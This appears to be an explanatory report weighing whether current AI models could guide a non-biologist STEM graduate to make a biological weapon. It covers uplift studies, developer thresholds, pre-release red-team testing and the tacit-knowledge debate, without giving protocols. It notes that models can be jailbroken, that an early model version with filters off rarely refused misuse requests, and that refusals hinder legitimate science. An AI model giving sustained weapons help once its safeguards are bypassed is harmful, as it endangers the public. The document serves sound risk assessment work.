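# Whether a STEM graduate without biology training could make a biological weapon with current AI models

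## What the question asks and how it can be tested

A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism, or a toxin from a living thing, prepared for use against people, animals or crops. Successful attacks are very rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives one common explanation, that the people who want to do this kind of harm seldom have the training for it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer detailed questions about biology and might supply some of that training.

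Concern about amateurs predates current AI models. In 2014, *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* examined predictions from 2003 and 2008 that people would soon engineer organisms at home. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, made the concern more specific in January 2026, when he wrote that models without safeguards were nearing the point where they could guide someone with a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), but not in biology, through the whole process of making a biological weapon. To test this claim, researchers must first define who the person is, which model they use, what counts as finishing, and what the result is compared with.

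### The person, the model and the finish line

The graduate can read technical papers and do the arithmetic, but has never worked at a laboratory bench and has no expert to consult. The usual term is novice, which here means someone with little or no hands-on biology experience, though studies define the limit differently. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial by the research group Active Site that admitted people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Half of them came from biological fields and about a third from other STEM subjects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 57 people who reported little to no experience of complex biological experiments, 47 of whom had STEM backgrounds. Neither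 group exactly matches the graduate in Amodei's claim, but both are close enough to be informative.

"Current models" is also ambiguous. Developers can test a model with its safeguards on (refusal training, filters, monitoring and access rules) to see what the public could get from the product, or with them off to see what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that many biology evaluations take place before developers add safeguards. Hong and colleagues likewise used models without safety classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous exchanges. Results from models without safeguards are still relevant to what the public could do, because safeguards can fail and because developers cannot enforce them on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

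As for the finish line, making something in a laboratory is a lower bar than having a usable weapon, which is a lower bar again than using it. Developers have had to choose their own wording, because their safety policies contain capability thresholds: levels of dangerous ability, defined in advance, that trigger stronger safeguards. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set the wordings of three developers side by side. For the lower of the biological thresholds they come to this:

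| Developer | Whom the model helps | What the help achieves | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds | Creating or obtaining, and deploying, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Not spelled out |
| OpenAI | "Novice" actors | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Extra expected harm at severe scale | Implied by the word "uplift" |

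An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave undergraduate STEM degrees as its example of a basic technical background, so Amodei's claim describes nearly the same person as his company's threshold. The three companies seem to be concerned about roughly the same danger. But a model could meet OpenAI's wording by helping someone create a threat they could never deploy, which would not be enough to meet Anthropic's.

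### Uplift

Experiments depend most on the last column of the table, uplift, which is how much better people do with an AI model than with the internet and other existing resources alone. To measure it, researchers must compare two groups of people, or the same people under two conditions, on the same task.

Judging how dangerous a model's answers look is no substitute for an uplift study. An alarming answer may repeat what any university library holds, and a dull answer about why a routine procedure keeps failing may be what a stuck person needs to continue. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) relied on the first point when it concluded that the public models of the time added no meaningful risk beyond internet access. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risk, stressed the second when he told Transformer that getting all the information already put together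 is very different from hunting for the pieces and probably failing. An uplift study can account for both points because it counts time saved and dead ends avoided, as well as new facts, as help from the model.

Organisations define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term for any gain in human performance from access to AI, that the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks, and that OpenAI has used it for the change between one model version and the next, which involves no human comparison. The word also suggests an improvement, although the measured difference can be zero or negative.

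A ratio alone is a poor measure of danger. If a model raises success from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, the uplift is fivefold, but nearly everyone still fails. If it raises success from 40% to 60%, the ratio is only 1.5, but 20 more people in every hundred succeed. The size of the group also matters. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates that about 20% of the world's roughly 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology could make a virus in a laboratory, against about 1% of some 20 million people with STEM bachelor's degrees. He then supposes that a future model raises those shares to 40% and 11%, which would add about 30,000 capable people to the first group and about 2 million to the second. These figures are one author's judgments about a hypothetical model, and most of the people counted would never want to try, but they show why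 a novice's absolute success rate deserves as much attention as the ratio.

They also show how much depends on the chance of success without AI. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, says that what novices could manage with the internet alone was a major point of disagreement before the Active Site trial. Without that starting figure, "twice as likely" could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 60%.

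### Stages that must all succeed

The production pipeline is the chain of stages from planning to a usable weapon. The reasoning here depends only on the stages coming in sequence and on failure at any one of them ending the attempt. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) builds a simple model of biological risk on this idea.

Suppose a project has five stages, and a novice with the internet has a 50% chance of succeeding at each, regardless of how the other stages went. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If a model raises the chance at each stage to 70%, the chance of completing all five rises to about 17%. A researcher who tested the stages separately could therefore report a modest 1.4-fold gain at each one and miss a more than fivefold gain overall.

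If the fifth stage instead has a 1% chance of success with or without the model, and the other four stages are as before, the novice completes the pipeline about 6 times in 10,000 without the model and about 24 times with it. The ratio is still nearly four, but the absolute gain is only about 18 in 10,000. Anterola and colleagues make the same point about actual pipelines. Language models help most with stages that mainly require information, while other stages are limited by physical obstacles or skill. Even perfect help with the first kind cannot raise the overall chance of success above the chance of completing the second kind.

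Much of the dispute about the hard stages concerns tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and usually learned by practice or from other people. A baker may be able to feel when dough is ready, for example, but be unable to explain how to someone who has the recipe. Hong and colleagues give laboratory examples, such as keeping work free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells look healthy. If models cannot convey tacit knowledge, the chance of success at one or more stages may stay near zero whatever else improves.

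The number of stages also matters. Suppose an expert has a 90% chance of success at each stage and a novice has 50%. Over five stages, the expert succeeds about 59% of the time and the novice about 3%. Over two stages, the expert succeeds 81% of the time and the novice 25%. *Who Should We Fear More* finds that, for this reason, the likely culprit in an attack with many steps is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous, but that weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of steps falls. A technology that removed a stage could therefore help novices more than one that made every stage a little easier.

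This arithmetic assumes that the stages are independent, which is doubtful because people differ in skill and carry that skill from one stage to the next. If half of all novices had a 90% chance at every stage and the other half had a 10% chance, the average at each stage would still be 50%, but about 30% of the whole group would complete all five, roughly ten times the earlier answer. Multiplying averages from separate tests is therefore a mistake. Multiplication is correct when each figure is the chance of success among those who passed every earlier stage, which is how Anterola and colleagues define their stage probabilities.

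Alternative routes also raise the overall chance of success. Where a stage offers several routes, a person fails only if all of them fail, so three independent routes with a 20% chance each give about a 49% chance of getting through. Repeated attempts have a similar effect for anyone with the time and money to make them. But an unnoticed flaw at one stage can ruin a later one, and tests that give every participant fresh, correct materials at each stage will not detect this. Simply multiplying the stage results could therefore give a figure that is too high or too low. Anterola and colleagues think the figure is too low where routes can replace one another.

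### The kinds of evidence, from least to most realistic

The easiest evidence to gather comes from knowledge tests, or benchmarks, in which researchers score a model on a fixed set of biology questions, often against experts' answers. These tests are easy to repeat with each new model, but they don't measure how well a person can use it. They can overestimate the help a novice would get, because specialists write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that one-question tests can also underestimate that help, since a real user can go back and forth with several models for hours. In their study, models working alone often beat novices who were using them, so a model's score is a poor guide to how well a person would score with its help. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends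 that developers publish three results together: the human alone, the AI alone, and the two combined.

METR observes that when models scored below experts on benchmarks, developers had some grounds for ruling out serious risk. Models now beat experts on most of these tests. A high score removes one reason to think a novice would fail, but it cannot show that a novice would succeed.

Written tasks that people carry out are more realistic, because they capture how people actually use a model. In one form, participants with and without a model answer hard biology questions over many hours. In another, they write a plan, and a panel of specialists judges whether it would work. Red teams, which probe a model or a plan for dangerous results before others find them, often work this way. But participants do no lab work, so these tasks barely test tacit knowledge. A plan's score is also the opinion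 of its judges, who can disagree and who never see the plan carried out.

Laboratory trials come closest to testing this question. The best are randomized controlled trials, which randomly assign people to work with or without the model, so that a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the model. Participants do real laboratory work with harmless stand-ins that require similar skills. Until recently, these trials were very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory studies, with 8 and 10 participants, and a written study by OpenAI with 100 (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The Active Site trial had 153 participants.

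Even a large trial may not test every step of making a weapon. Hong and colleagues gave participants an equipped laboratory and materials and set the tasks separately, so the trial did not cover obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or completing all the steps in sequence. A trial also reveals little about uplift if almost everyone fails the task or if most people can do it without AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers without AI mostly completed the protocol, which left little room for a model to help. METR adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate uplift in the real world. For instance, participants may be slow to learn how to use a model well, which would make the measured uplift too small.

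### Why nobody can test the whole pipeline

Testing this directly would require novices to try to make a weapon, and a more informative test would be a more serious crime and more dangerous. Computer security researchers can avoid this problem by building a closed practice network and letting an AI system attack it from start to finish. Anterola and colleagues looked for an equivalent test in biology and found none that covers the whole process, still distinguishes strong models from weak ones, and is widely accepted by developers.

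Low success rates would be hard to compare even if a harmless version of the entire pipeline existed. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs fewer than a hundred people in each group to distinguish 3% from 17%, as in the invented example, but more than two thousand to distinguish 1% from 2%. That doubling could still matter if the population in question includes millions of people.

Researchers therefore test parts of the process separately and combine the results by judgment, often by asking specialists to estimate the chance of success at each stage. In computer security, records of past intrusions can correct a bad estimate. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to provide such a record, and Anterola and colleagues accept that the stage estimates cannot be validated against events that have not happened. Experts in a report by the Federation of American Scientists (2026)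 add that biological data are uncertain, which makes it hard to set a credible baseline even for individual parts of the process.

Outsiders also see only part of what developers measure. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* warns that publishing the details of a biology test can draw attention to the misuse it was meant to study. It proposes sharing some findings with the public and others with narrower audiences.

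## The case that current models bring the task within reach

Nobody can test the whole process of making a biological weapon, so the case that current models bring it within a novice's reach is an argument supported by partial measurements. Amodei gives the fullest public version in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He runs a company that builds these models, so he has seen test results that outsiders have not, and he also has an interest in how people interpret them.

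### Ability and motive

Amodei begins by observing that mass killing takes both the desire and the ability, and that few people have had both. He suspects the two may even be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague today is probably a resourceful molecular biologist with a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. The "disturbed loner" who wants to kill many people usually lacks the skill and discipline.

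Amodei admits exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind a series of biological attacks in 2001. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995. It also tried to make biological weapons but failed, even with a trained virologist among its members. Amodei takes that failure as a sign of how high the barrier was at the time.

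One objection is that many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to contradict the negative correlation. Amodei answers that this is to be expected if attacks are hard, because only able people succeed and enter the record. He predicts that if attacks became easier, less able people with the same wish would start to appear, as they do in crimes that need little skill, such as school shootings. The reply is sound, but if the record leaves out people who were deterred by difficulty, it can't be used to estimate how many of them there are.

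An AI model that supplied the missing ability would break the link between skill and restraint. Amodei is concerned about the total risk across millions of people and several years, when a single successful attack could kill millions. He writes that he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible.

### Help that lasts for weeks

When Anthropic first raised this risk in 2023, sceptics replied that everything a model could tell people was already on Google. Amodei disagrees, arguing that genomes are freely available but some key steps and a great deal of practical know-how are not.

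He worries most about guidance over time. He compares it to technical support, where a person with no special knowledge describes what went wrong, gets advice, tries again and reports back. For a weapon, he thinks, this might go on for weeks or months. If he is right, tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle than it looks, because a model that can diagnose each failure as it happens does not have to explain the whole skill in advance. This concern also explains why he is unimpressed when somebody tricks a model into revealing one item, such as a genome sequence. Anthropic designs its filters to stop sustained help with the obscure steps, and a single document provides very little of that help.

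One weakness of the comparison with technical support is that a novice at a laboratory bench may not notice that anything has gone wrong, or may describe it badly, whereas a caller can usually read out the error message. Each new attempt also uses up time and materials.

### What the claim is, and what supports it

Amodei's sentence about the STEM graduate is more guarded than most summaries of it. He thinks models are probably "approaching the point" at which, "without safeguards", they "could be useful in enabling" such a person to complete every step of production. "Approaching" implies that models have not reached that point, and a model could be "useful in enabling" production while most people still failed to complete it. The sentence also covers only production, not release. Elsewhere in the essay he makes a stronger claim, that models may already have the knowledge needed to create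 and release biological weapons from start to finish, but having that knowledge is different from getting a novice to carry it out.

The condition "without safeguards" matters just as much. It describes the bare model, while the version of Claude, Anthropic's model, that ordinary users get has refusal training and a classifier that blocks weapons-related answers. Amodei calls the classifiers highly robust. He also writes that Anthropic added them as a second line of defence because all models can be jailbroken, or tricked into ignoring their training. His claim therefore applies to the public wherever safeguards fail or are missing. He notes that some companies have no such classifiers, that nothing requires any company to keep them, and that they account for close to 5% of the cost of running some Anthropic models, so a competitor could save money by dropping them.

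Amodei gives only one figure as evidence. He writes that, as of mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements showed that models might be giving substantial uplift in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". He does not give the tasks, the number of people tested or the success rates, and without a baseline rate readers cannot judge how large the increase is. He also does not say whether the areas are successive stages, in which case the gains would multiply.

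The rest of the case is extrapolation. The measurements date from mid-2025 and the claim from January 2026, and Amodei thinks most sceptics underrate how fast the technology improves. He says they have retreated from one objection to the next, first claiming that models add nothing beyond a search engine, then that they help only with theory and not with acquiring a weapon. That history is a fair reason to distrust confident statements about what models will never do. It is weaker evidence about what current models can do, because the sceptics' latest objection could be right even if their earlier ones were wrong.

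### How developers wrote the worry into policy

Developers turned this concern into capability thresholds, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes as if-then commitments, with biology as its example. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes emerging agreement on a threshold of "non-expert uplift", meaning specialised knowledge, troubleshooting or step-by-step instruction that meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time a low-skilled person would need. It explains that few developers try to set a limit on risk itself, as a probability of a given amount of harm, because future risks are too complex and uncertain to estimate reliably.

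Anthropic has rewritten its threshold more than once. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the announcement of the October 2024 version, treated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. In March 2025 the company added a second threshold, for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

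- **CB-1, for known weapons.** The model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain one and deploy it. Anthropic still gives an undergraduate STEM degree as its example.
- **CB-2, for novel weapons.** The model can stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The user is a team with, for instance, millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from top programmes, and the weapon could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

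Only CB-1 concerns the graduate. Anthropic reworded CB-2 in May 2026 and called the change a clarification. The earlier text referred to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". Whether a physics graduate qualifies depends on how one reads "relevant". A model reaches the lower threshold, "High", when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The framework measures that help against a 2021 baseline, which predates ChatGPT, so the comparison includes several years of AI progress, and a new model can be High without being more helpful than the one before it. A model reaches the next threshold, "Critical", if it could enable experts to develop highly dangerous new threats, or could complete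 the laboratory work through connected equipment with no human involved.

OpenAI also doesn't specify how many novices the model must help. A critic points out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the wording could mean 0.01% of them or all of them. Righetti estimates that some 20 million people have STEM bachelor's degrees, and 0.01% of that group is 2,000 people. Both readings might justify safeguards, but they imply very different things about what a typical graduate could do.

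Google DeepMind's definition is based on an actor's resources, while the other two are based on training. Under the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical capability level when it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift, compared with a world without generative AI, to add expected harm at severe scale. A skilled biologist with little money could fall under this definition, so a model might reach the level without enabling any novice. In April 2026 Google added a lower level for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm.

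### When developers treated the thresholds as reached

In April 2025 OpenAI still judged that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, could not pose severe biological risks, though it expected this to change soon. Two months later OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said he expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the company's "High" capability threshold (Fortune, 2025). In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI accepted that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remained a barrier, but added that such barriers "are not absolute".

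In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold requiring them, though it had not determined that it had. Amodei describes the tests of that period as showing that models were starting to get close to the point where they might pose a risk. Anthropic applied the same protections to Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology. It too called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

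The language has since become firmer, at least at Anthropic. *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on the company's policy, records CB-1 as "likely crossed" by Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, on the grounds that it offers specific, actionable information that saves even experts substantial time. That is evidence that the model is knowledgeable, but a novice may not know how to use its answers as an expert does.

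OpenAI's recent decisions show what evidence it uses for a High rating. On 30 October 2026 it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations that has the same parameters as its main model, GPT-6 Astra, but refuses fewer questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model High and not Critical, after it passed the indicative scores for High on three of four evaluations. For that count, OpenAI scored every refusal as a correct answer, in case safety training was hiding what the model knew. The biological tests in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) cover laboratory protocols, troubleshooting, risk-related knowledge and several prediction tasks. They measure the model's answers, although the definition of High concerns what a novice could do with them. OpenAI cautions that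 the tests do not fully examine the ability to cause harm.

Google's framework does not list any model as having reached either of its levels. Google sets "alert thresholds" below the critical level, which should warn the company before a model reaches it, so an alert does not necessarily mean that a model has reached the critical level.

### What "we cannot rule it out" means

Deciding to add safeguards takes less evidence than concluding that novices can make a weapon. Suppose tests leave a 10% chance that a model would let many novices succeed. The model probably lacks this ability, but a developer would still be reckless to release it unprotected when safeguards cost a few per cent of running costs and failure could kill millions of people. The 10% is invented, but the same reasoning applies to any low probability of a very large harm.

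A developer may also be unable to rule out the danger because its tests are weak, whether or not its model is dangerous. A developer that had run no tests could truthfully say that it could not rule the danger out. Once models began to beat experts on written tests, developers lost their main reason for reassurance, whether or not novices had gained anything. Developers' procedures are also cautious. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, which is sensible for a safety policy but makes its ratings a poor estimate of what a typical user would achieve.

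A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability may later confirm it, as OpenAI did in computer security. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had Critical cyberattack abilities. After gathering more evidence, it stated in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold. Biology has no equivalent of the practice networks on which security researchers can test a whole attack, so a developer could remain unsure for years whether its model would enable a novice to make a biological weapon.

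People who hold this view reply that waiting for such a finding is unacceptable, because the most convincing proof would be an attack. Amodei argues that the motive "only has to materialize once". He also argues that defence is at a disadvantage because a disease spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment must be organised quickly across whole populations. OpenAI also accepts that significant safeguards may be necessary against harms that have never happened.

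This is a good argument for measures whose burden is small compared with the possible harm. It doesn't show how strict the measures should be, because a large enough imagined harm would justify almost any restriction on almost any evidence. Safeguards also hinder legitimate science. On one test of risk-related knowledge, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of questions, while the version OpenAI made for approved laboratories refused 9.4%. Amodei seems to accept that the argument is limited. He supports company safeguards and transparency laws now, thinks targeted legislation on biological weapons may soon be due, and writes that much stronger action on AI in general would need better evidence of imminent, concrete danger than exists today.

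### Developers as judges of their own models

The company that sells the model makes each of these decisions. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders reviews the results and recommends a decision, which the company's leadership can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. The group can choose whether to ask for independent expert opinions. OpenAI describes the decision as a "holistic judgment", and Google concedes that its own assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Both allow themselves to consider whether rivals have released similar models with weaker safeguards.

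An AI company can benefit from understating the danger, because it avoids the cost of safeguards and annoys fewer customers. It can also benefit from overstating the danger, which makes its product look powerful and may win support for the regulation it prefers. Outsiders cannot easily tell which incentive is stronger when the company gives a multiple without the numbers behind it, as Amodei does. Anthropic partly agrees with this criticism, writing in its current policy that third parties should probably decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate, ideally across the whole industry.

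Independent testers can catch a faulty safeguard in time to fix it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers OpenAI's newest flagship model, which the group received on 26 October, three weeks before its public release. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings four days later. It found mixed changes in biological ability since earlier models and no distinct jump. In one test of misuse, an early version with the outer filters switched off rarely refused requests. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all, while the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. It is harder to check in three weeks whether a graduate could finish the work with the safeguards off, and SecureBio tested the model without involving novices.

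## The case that hands-on skill still stops a novice

Amodei's comparison with technical support holds only if a novice who gets good advice can carry it out. Many people who have worked at a laboratory bench or studied past weapons programmes doubt this. They think that instructions were never the main obstacle, and that better instructions from a model therefore leave most of the difficulty in place.

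### Having the recipe

The Golden Gate Institute for AI has published a popular version of this argument in a series of essays. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* draws on interviews with biosecurity professionals who had decades of laboratory experience. In the next essay, *Tacit Knowledge* (2026), she points out that scientists published procedures for most of the relevant techniques long ago, and that language models have only made them quicker to find. She compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and then failing repeatedly under that person's supervision.

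Her main example is pipetting, which means moving a small, exact amount of liquid with a tool like an eye dropper. Every biology student does it, yet some need more than 50 attempts to get it right. A written procedure may call for pipetting "gently", but how gently depends on the liquid, the instrument and the sample. A novice who gets it wrong can ruin the sample without knowing why.

Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, warns in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that unleashing a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. His warning is a reason to doubt that a recipe is enough, though it leaves open how long a determined person would need to learn the rest.

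*Book review*, a blog post, describes a harmless example. The blogger was using old documents to learn how to freeze cells, and lost a fourth batch by misjudging how cloudy the container should look. Other people had solved this problem decades earlier, but the blogger had no hands-on experience. A chatbot might have helped at that point.

*Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2015) was the main scholarly statement of this case. It concluded that developing biological weapons is slow, difficult and expensive, and that the results rarely match the investment. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the former American and Soviet programmes.

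In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley traces the belief that biological weapons are easy to make to analysts' experience with nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb requires special material that is very hard to make, so analysts learned to judge a nuclear programme by its access to material and technology. When they applied the same test to biology, where much of the equipment also has civilian uses, they concluded that biological weapons must be easy. She thinks they focused on the wrong barrier, and that a lack of knowledge is what holds back a biological programme.

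She also describes asking a former Soviet weapons scientist whether a terrorist group could do the work, and he said of course it could. She then asked him to go through the process from beginning to end, and at each step he thought of something else the group would have to know. By the end he had changed his mind, and former American weapons scientists did much the same. Experts may forget how much they know, and so overestimate what a novice could do when they answer quickly. But an interviewer who asks only about difficulties can also lead an expert to underestimate it.

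### Weak, somatic and communal knowledge

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak describe three kinds of tacit knowledge that researchers distinguish, but reject the conclusion that others draw from them.

Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgment that could be written down but usually isn't, or is hard to find. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gave an example on Hear This Idea. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported such high measurements of the quality of sapphire, which is used in laser technology, that Western scientists suspected them of making the figures up. The method involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union broke up, one of the Soviet scientists visited a British laboratory, where his hosts had used animal fat as the grease. He showed them that he used oil from his own skin, a detail that one sentence could have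 conveyed.

**Somatic** tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as the ability to ride a bicycle, which people learn by practising rather than by reading a description. The British scientists still needed about a year to match the Soviet results after seeing the method.

**Communal** tacit knowledge belongs to a group. The staff of a restaurant kitchen know who will need the oven next and when to start the sauce, but a cook who leaves takes only part of that knowledge with them. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that communal knowledge tends to disappear when a team breaks up. The American nuclear programme lost knowledge this way, and struggled in the early 2000s to remake a material after the specialists who understood it had retired.

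A language model should help most with the weak kind, since someone may have written down the missing detail somewhere obscure, or the model may infer it. Revill and Jefferson concluded in *Tacit Knowledge and the Biological Weapons Regime* (2014), years before chatbots became common, that information technology was partly eroding tacit knowledge. Somatic skill still requires the person to practise, though a model can suggest what to practise. Olvera notes that AI systems can also give feedback on video of a person's hands.

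Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to treating all tacit knowledge as the weak kind, meaning tips that could be written down but haven't been. She argues that some of it is unconscious and passes from teacher to pupil without either noticing. She adds that no one person can hold every form of tacit knowledge, and that replicating earlier work requires all of them. This is a much stronger claim than Olvera's. If she is right, a graduate working alone lacks something that neither advice nor practice will supply.

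### Why funded programmes struggled

The main evidence for this view comes from programmes that had money, staff and time. Soviet authorities recruited leading specialists from a local university for a new institute, and experienced weapons scientists from another facility trained them. The recruits still spent about five years learning the work, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea. Veterans of the American programme told her they had started from nothing and needed about two decades before they felt they knew enough.

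Moving existing work to a new site was also slow. In one case that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes, a Soviet institute sent another site samples and extensive written procedures for a weapon it had designed, but the site took five years to produce it. The local staff gained the missing know-how only when scientists from the institute came to work with them, and adapting the procedure to the site's equipment, expertise and surroundings took a further three years of experiments. The staff were trained and had official support and the full written record, so the case is good evidence that documents alone are not enough. It is weaker evidence about any single skill, because the staff had to master a whole industrial process.

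Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the difficulty of making biological weapons to organisation as much as biology. Know-how spreads when people work closely together for long periods, talk freely and admit mistakes. Secret programmes limit this exchange by dividing staff into compartments. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a discussion of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book that included the author, describes how such problems affected the Soviet programme. Officials interfered in scientific matters, rival bodies competed for resources, frightened staff falsified results, and discoveries at one facility did not reach the others. The work therefore lacked the continuity people need to build up skill.

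Aum Shinrikyo had similar problems on a smaller scale. Olvera writes that the cult had an estimated $1 billion and specialists who included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. Philip Egert, a contributor to the roundtable, writes that secret programmes tend to choose people for loyalty over competence and to make decisions out of fear. He argues that the cult suffered more from this because it had no state behind it. It also lost know-how when it moved out of Tokyo for security reasons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that Aum was unusually well placed, because its resources and stable surroundings made it more like a state than most terrorist groups are.

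A lone graduate would have far less money and expertise than any of these programmes, but would avoid some of their problems, because one person has no rival departments and no need to pass know-how between teams. The programmes struggled with both the science and the running of a large secret organisation, and only the first difficulty applies fully to someone working alone.

The record is also thin, because the book compares only five programmes. It uses more than five factors to explain their outcomes, so it is hard to tell which factor stopped any one programme. Alexander Montgomery, another contributor to the roundtable, wondered how the Soviet programme had ever produced anything useful, given its long list of problems. He concluded that its failures were a poor test of what genetic engineering could do. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that the factors act in combination and that no single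 one explains success or failure. That may well be true, but then it is harder to predict what would happen if AI changed only one of them.

### SecureBio's reply

SecureBio's scientists published *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* in October 2026, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. Jia and colleagues accept that tacit knowledge exists. Their complaint is that people use the term for everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing a failure nobody has met before, and so make several barriers of very different heights look like one high one. They prefer to rank skills by how hard they are to learn, from routine execution at one end to expert judgment at the other:

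| Skill | What it involves | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Simple hand skills in which success is easy to recognise | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a workflow | Following a procedure in order and on time, without missing steps | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Spotting known problems that have documented remedies | Weeks to months |
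| Improving a procedure | Adjusting it to local equipment and conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing new failures | Working out problems that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues largely agree with the sceptics about skills at the expert end of the range. They call these skills legitimate barriers for novices, because learning them often takes years of practice and access to mentors who are hard to find. They also think most academic writing on tacit knowledge is about these skills.

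They disagree about the other end. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition in which teams engineer harmless biological systems. Amateurs work in community laboratories, and some teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Jia and colleagues say so many people manage this because good training material is easy to find, competence takes weeks, and many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error.

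This evidence makes it hard to argue that laboratory work in general is beyond a STEM graduate, but it doesn't show that the graduate could make a weapon. To conclude that, SecureBio must also assume that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills. If that route also required expert judgment, the ease of learning the basics would make little difference. Proving the assumption publicly would mean describing the route, so most readers can only decide how far to trust the people who assert it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's opposing claim, that every form of tacit knowledge is necessary, is easier to check because it rests on published history, but that history comes from much larger efforts.

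### Learning without a teacher

Most of SecureBio's examples involve some teaching. A biology degree takes years and includes laboratory classes with an instructor, and iGEM teams normally have academic advisers. The teenagers working at home are closer to the case of a graduate without biology training, but successful amateurs are the ones who write about their experiments, and nobody counts those who gave up.

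SecureBio estimates that manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, so working alone multiplies the time by perhaps seven. The other rows of its table each give a single range. If the same multiple applied to them, "weeks to months" would become months to years for someone with no teacher. There is no evidence that it does, and the multiple could be larger or smaller. But a person learning to pipette can usually see whether it worked, whereas a mistake in a longer procedure may not show until much later, when it is hard to trace, unless a good teacher notices it at the time.

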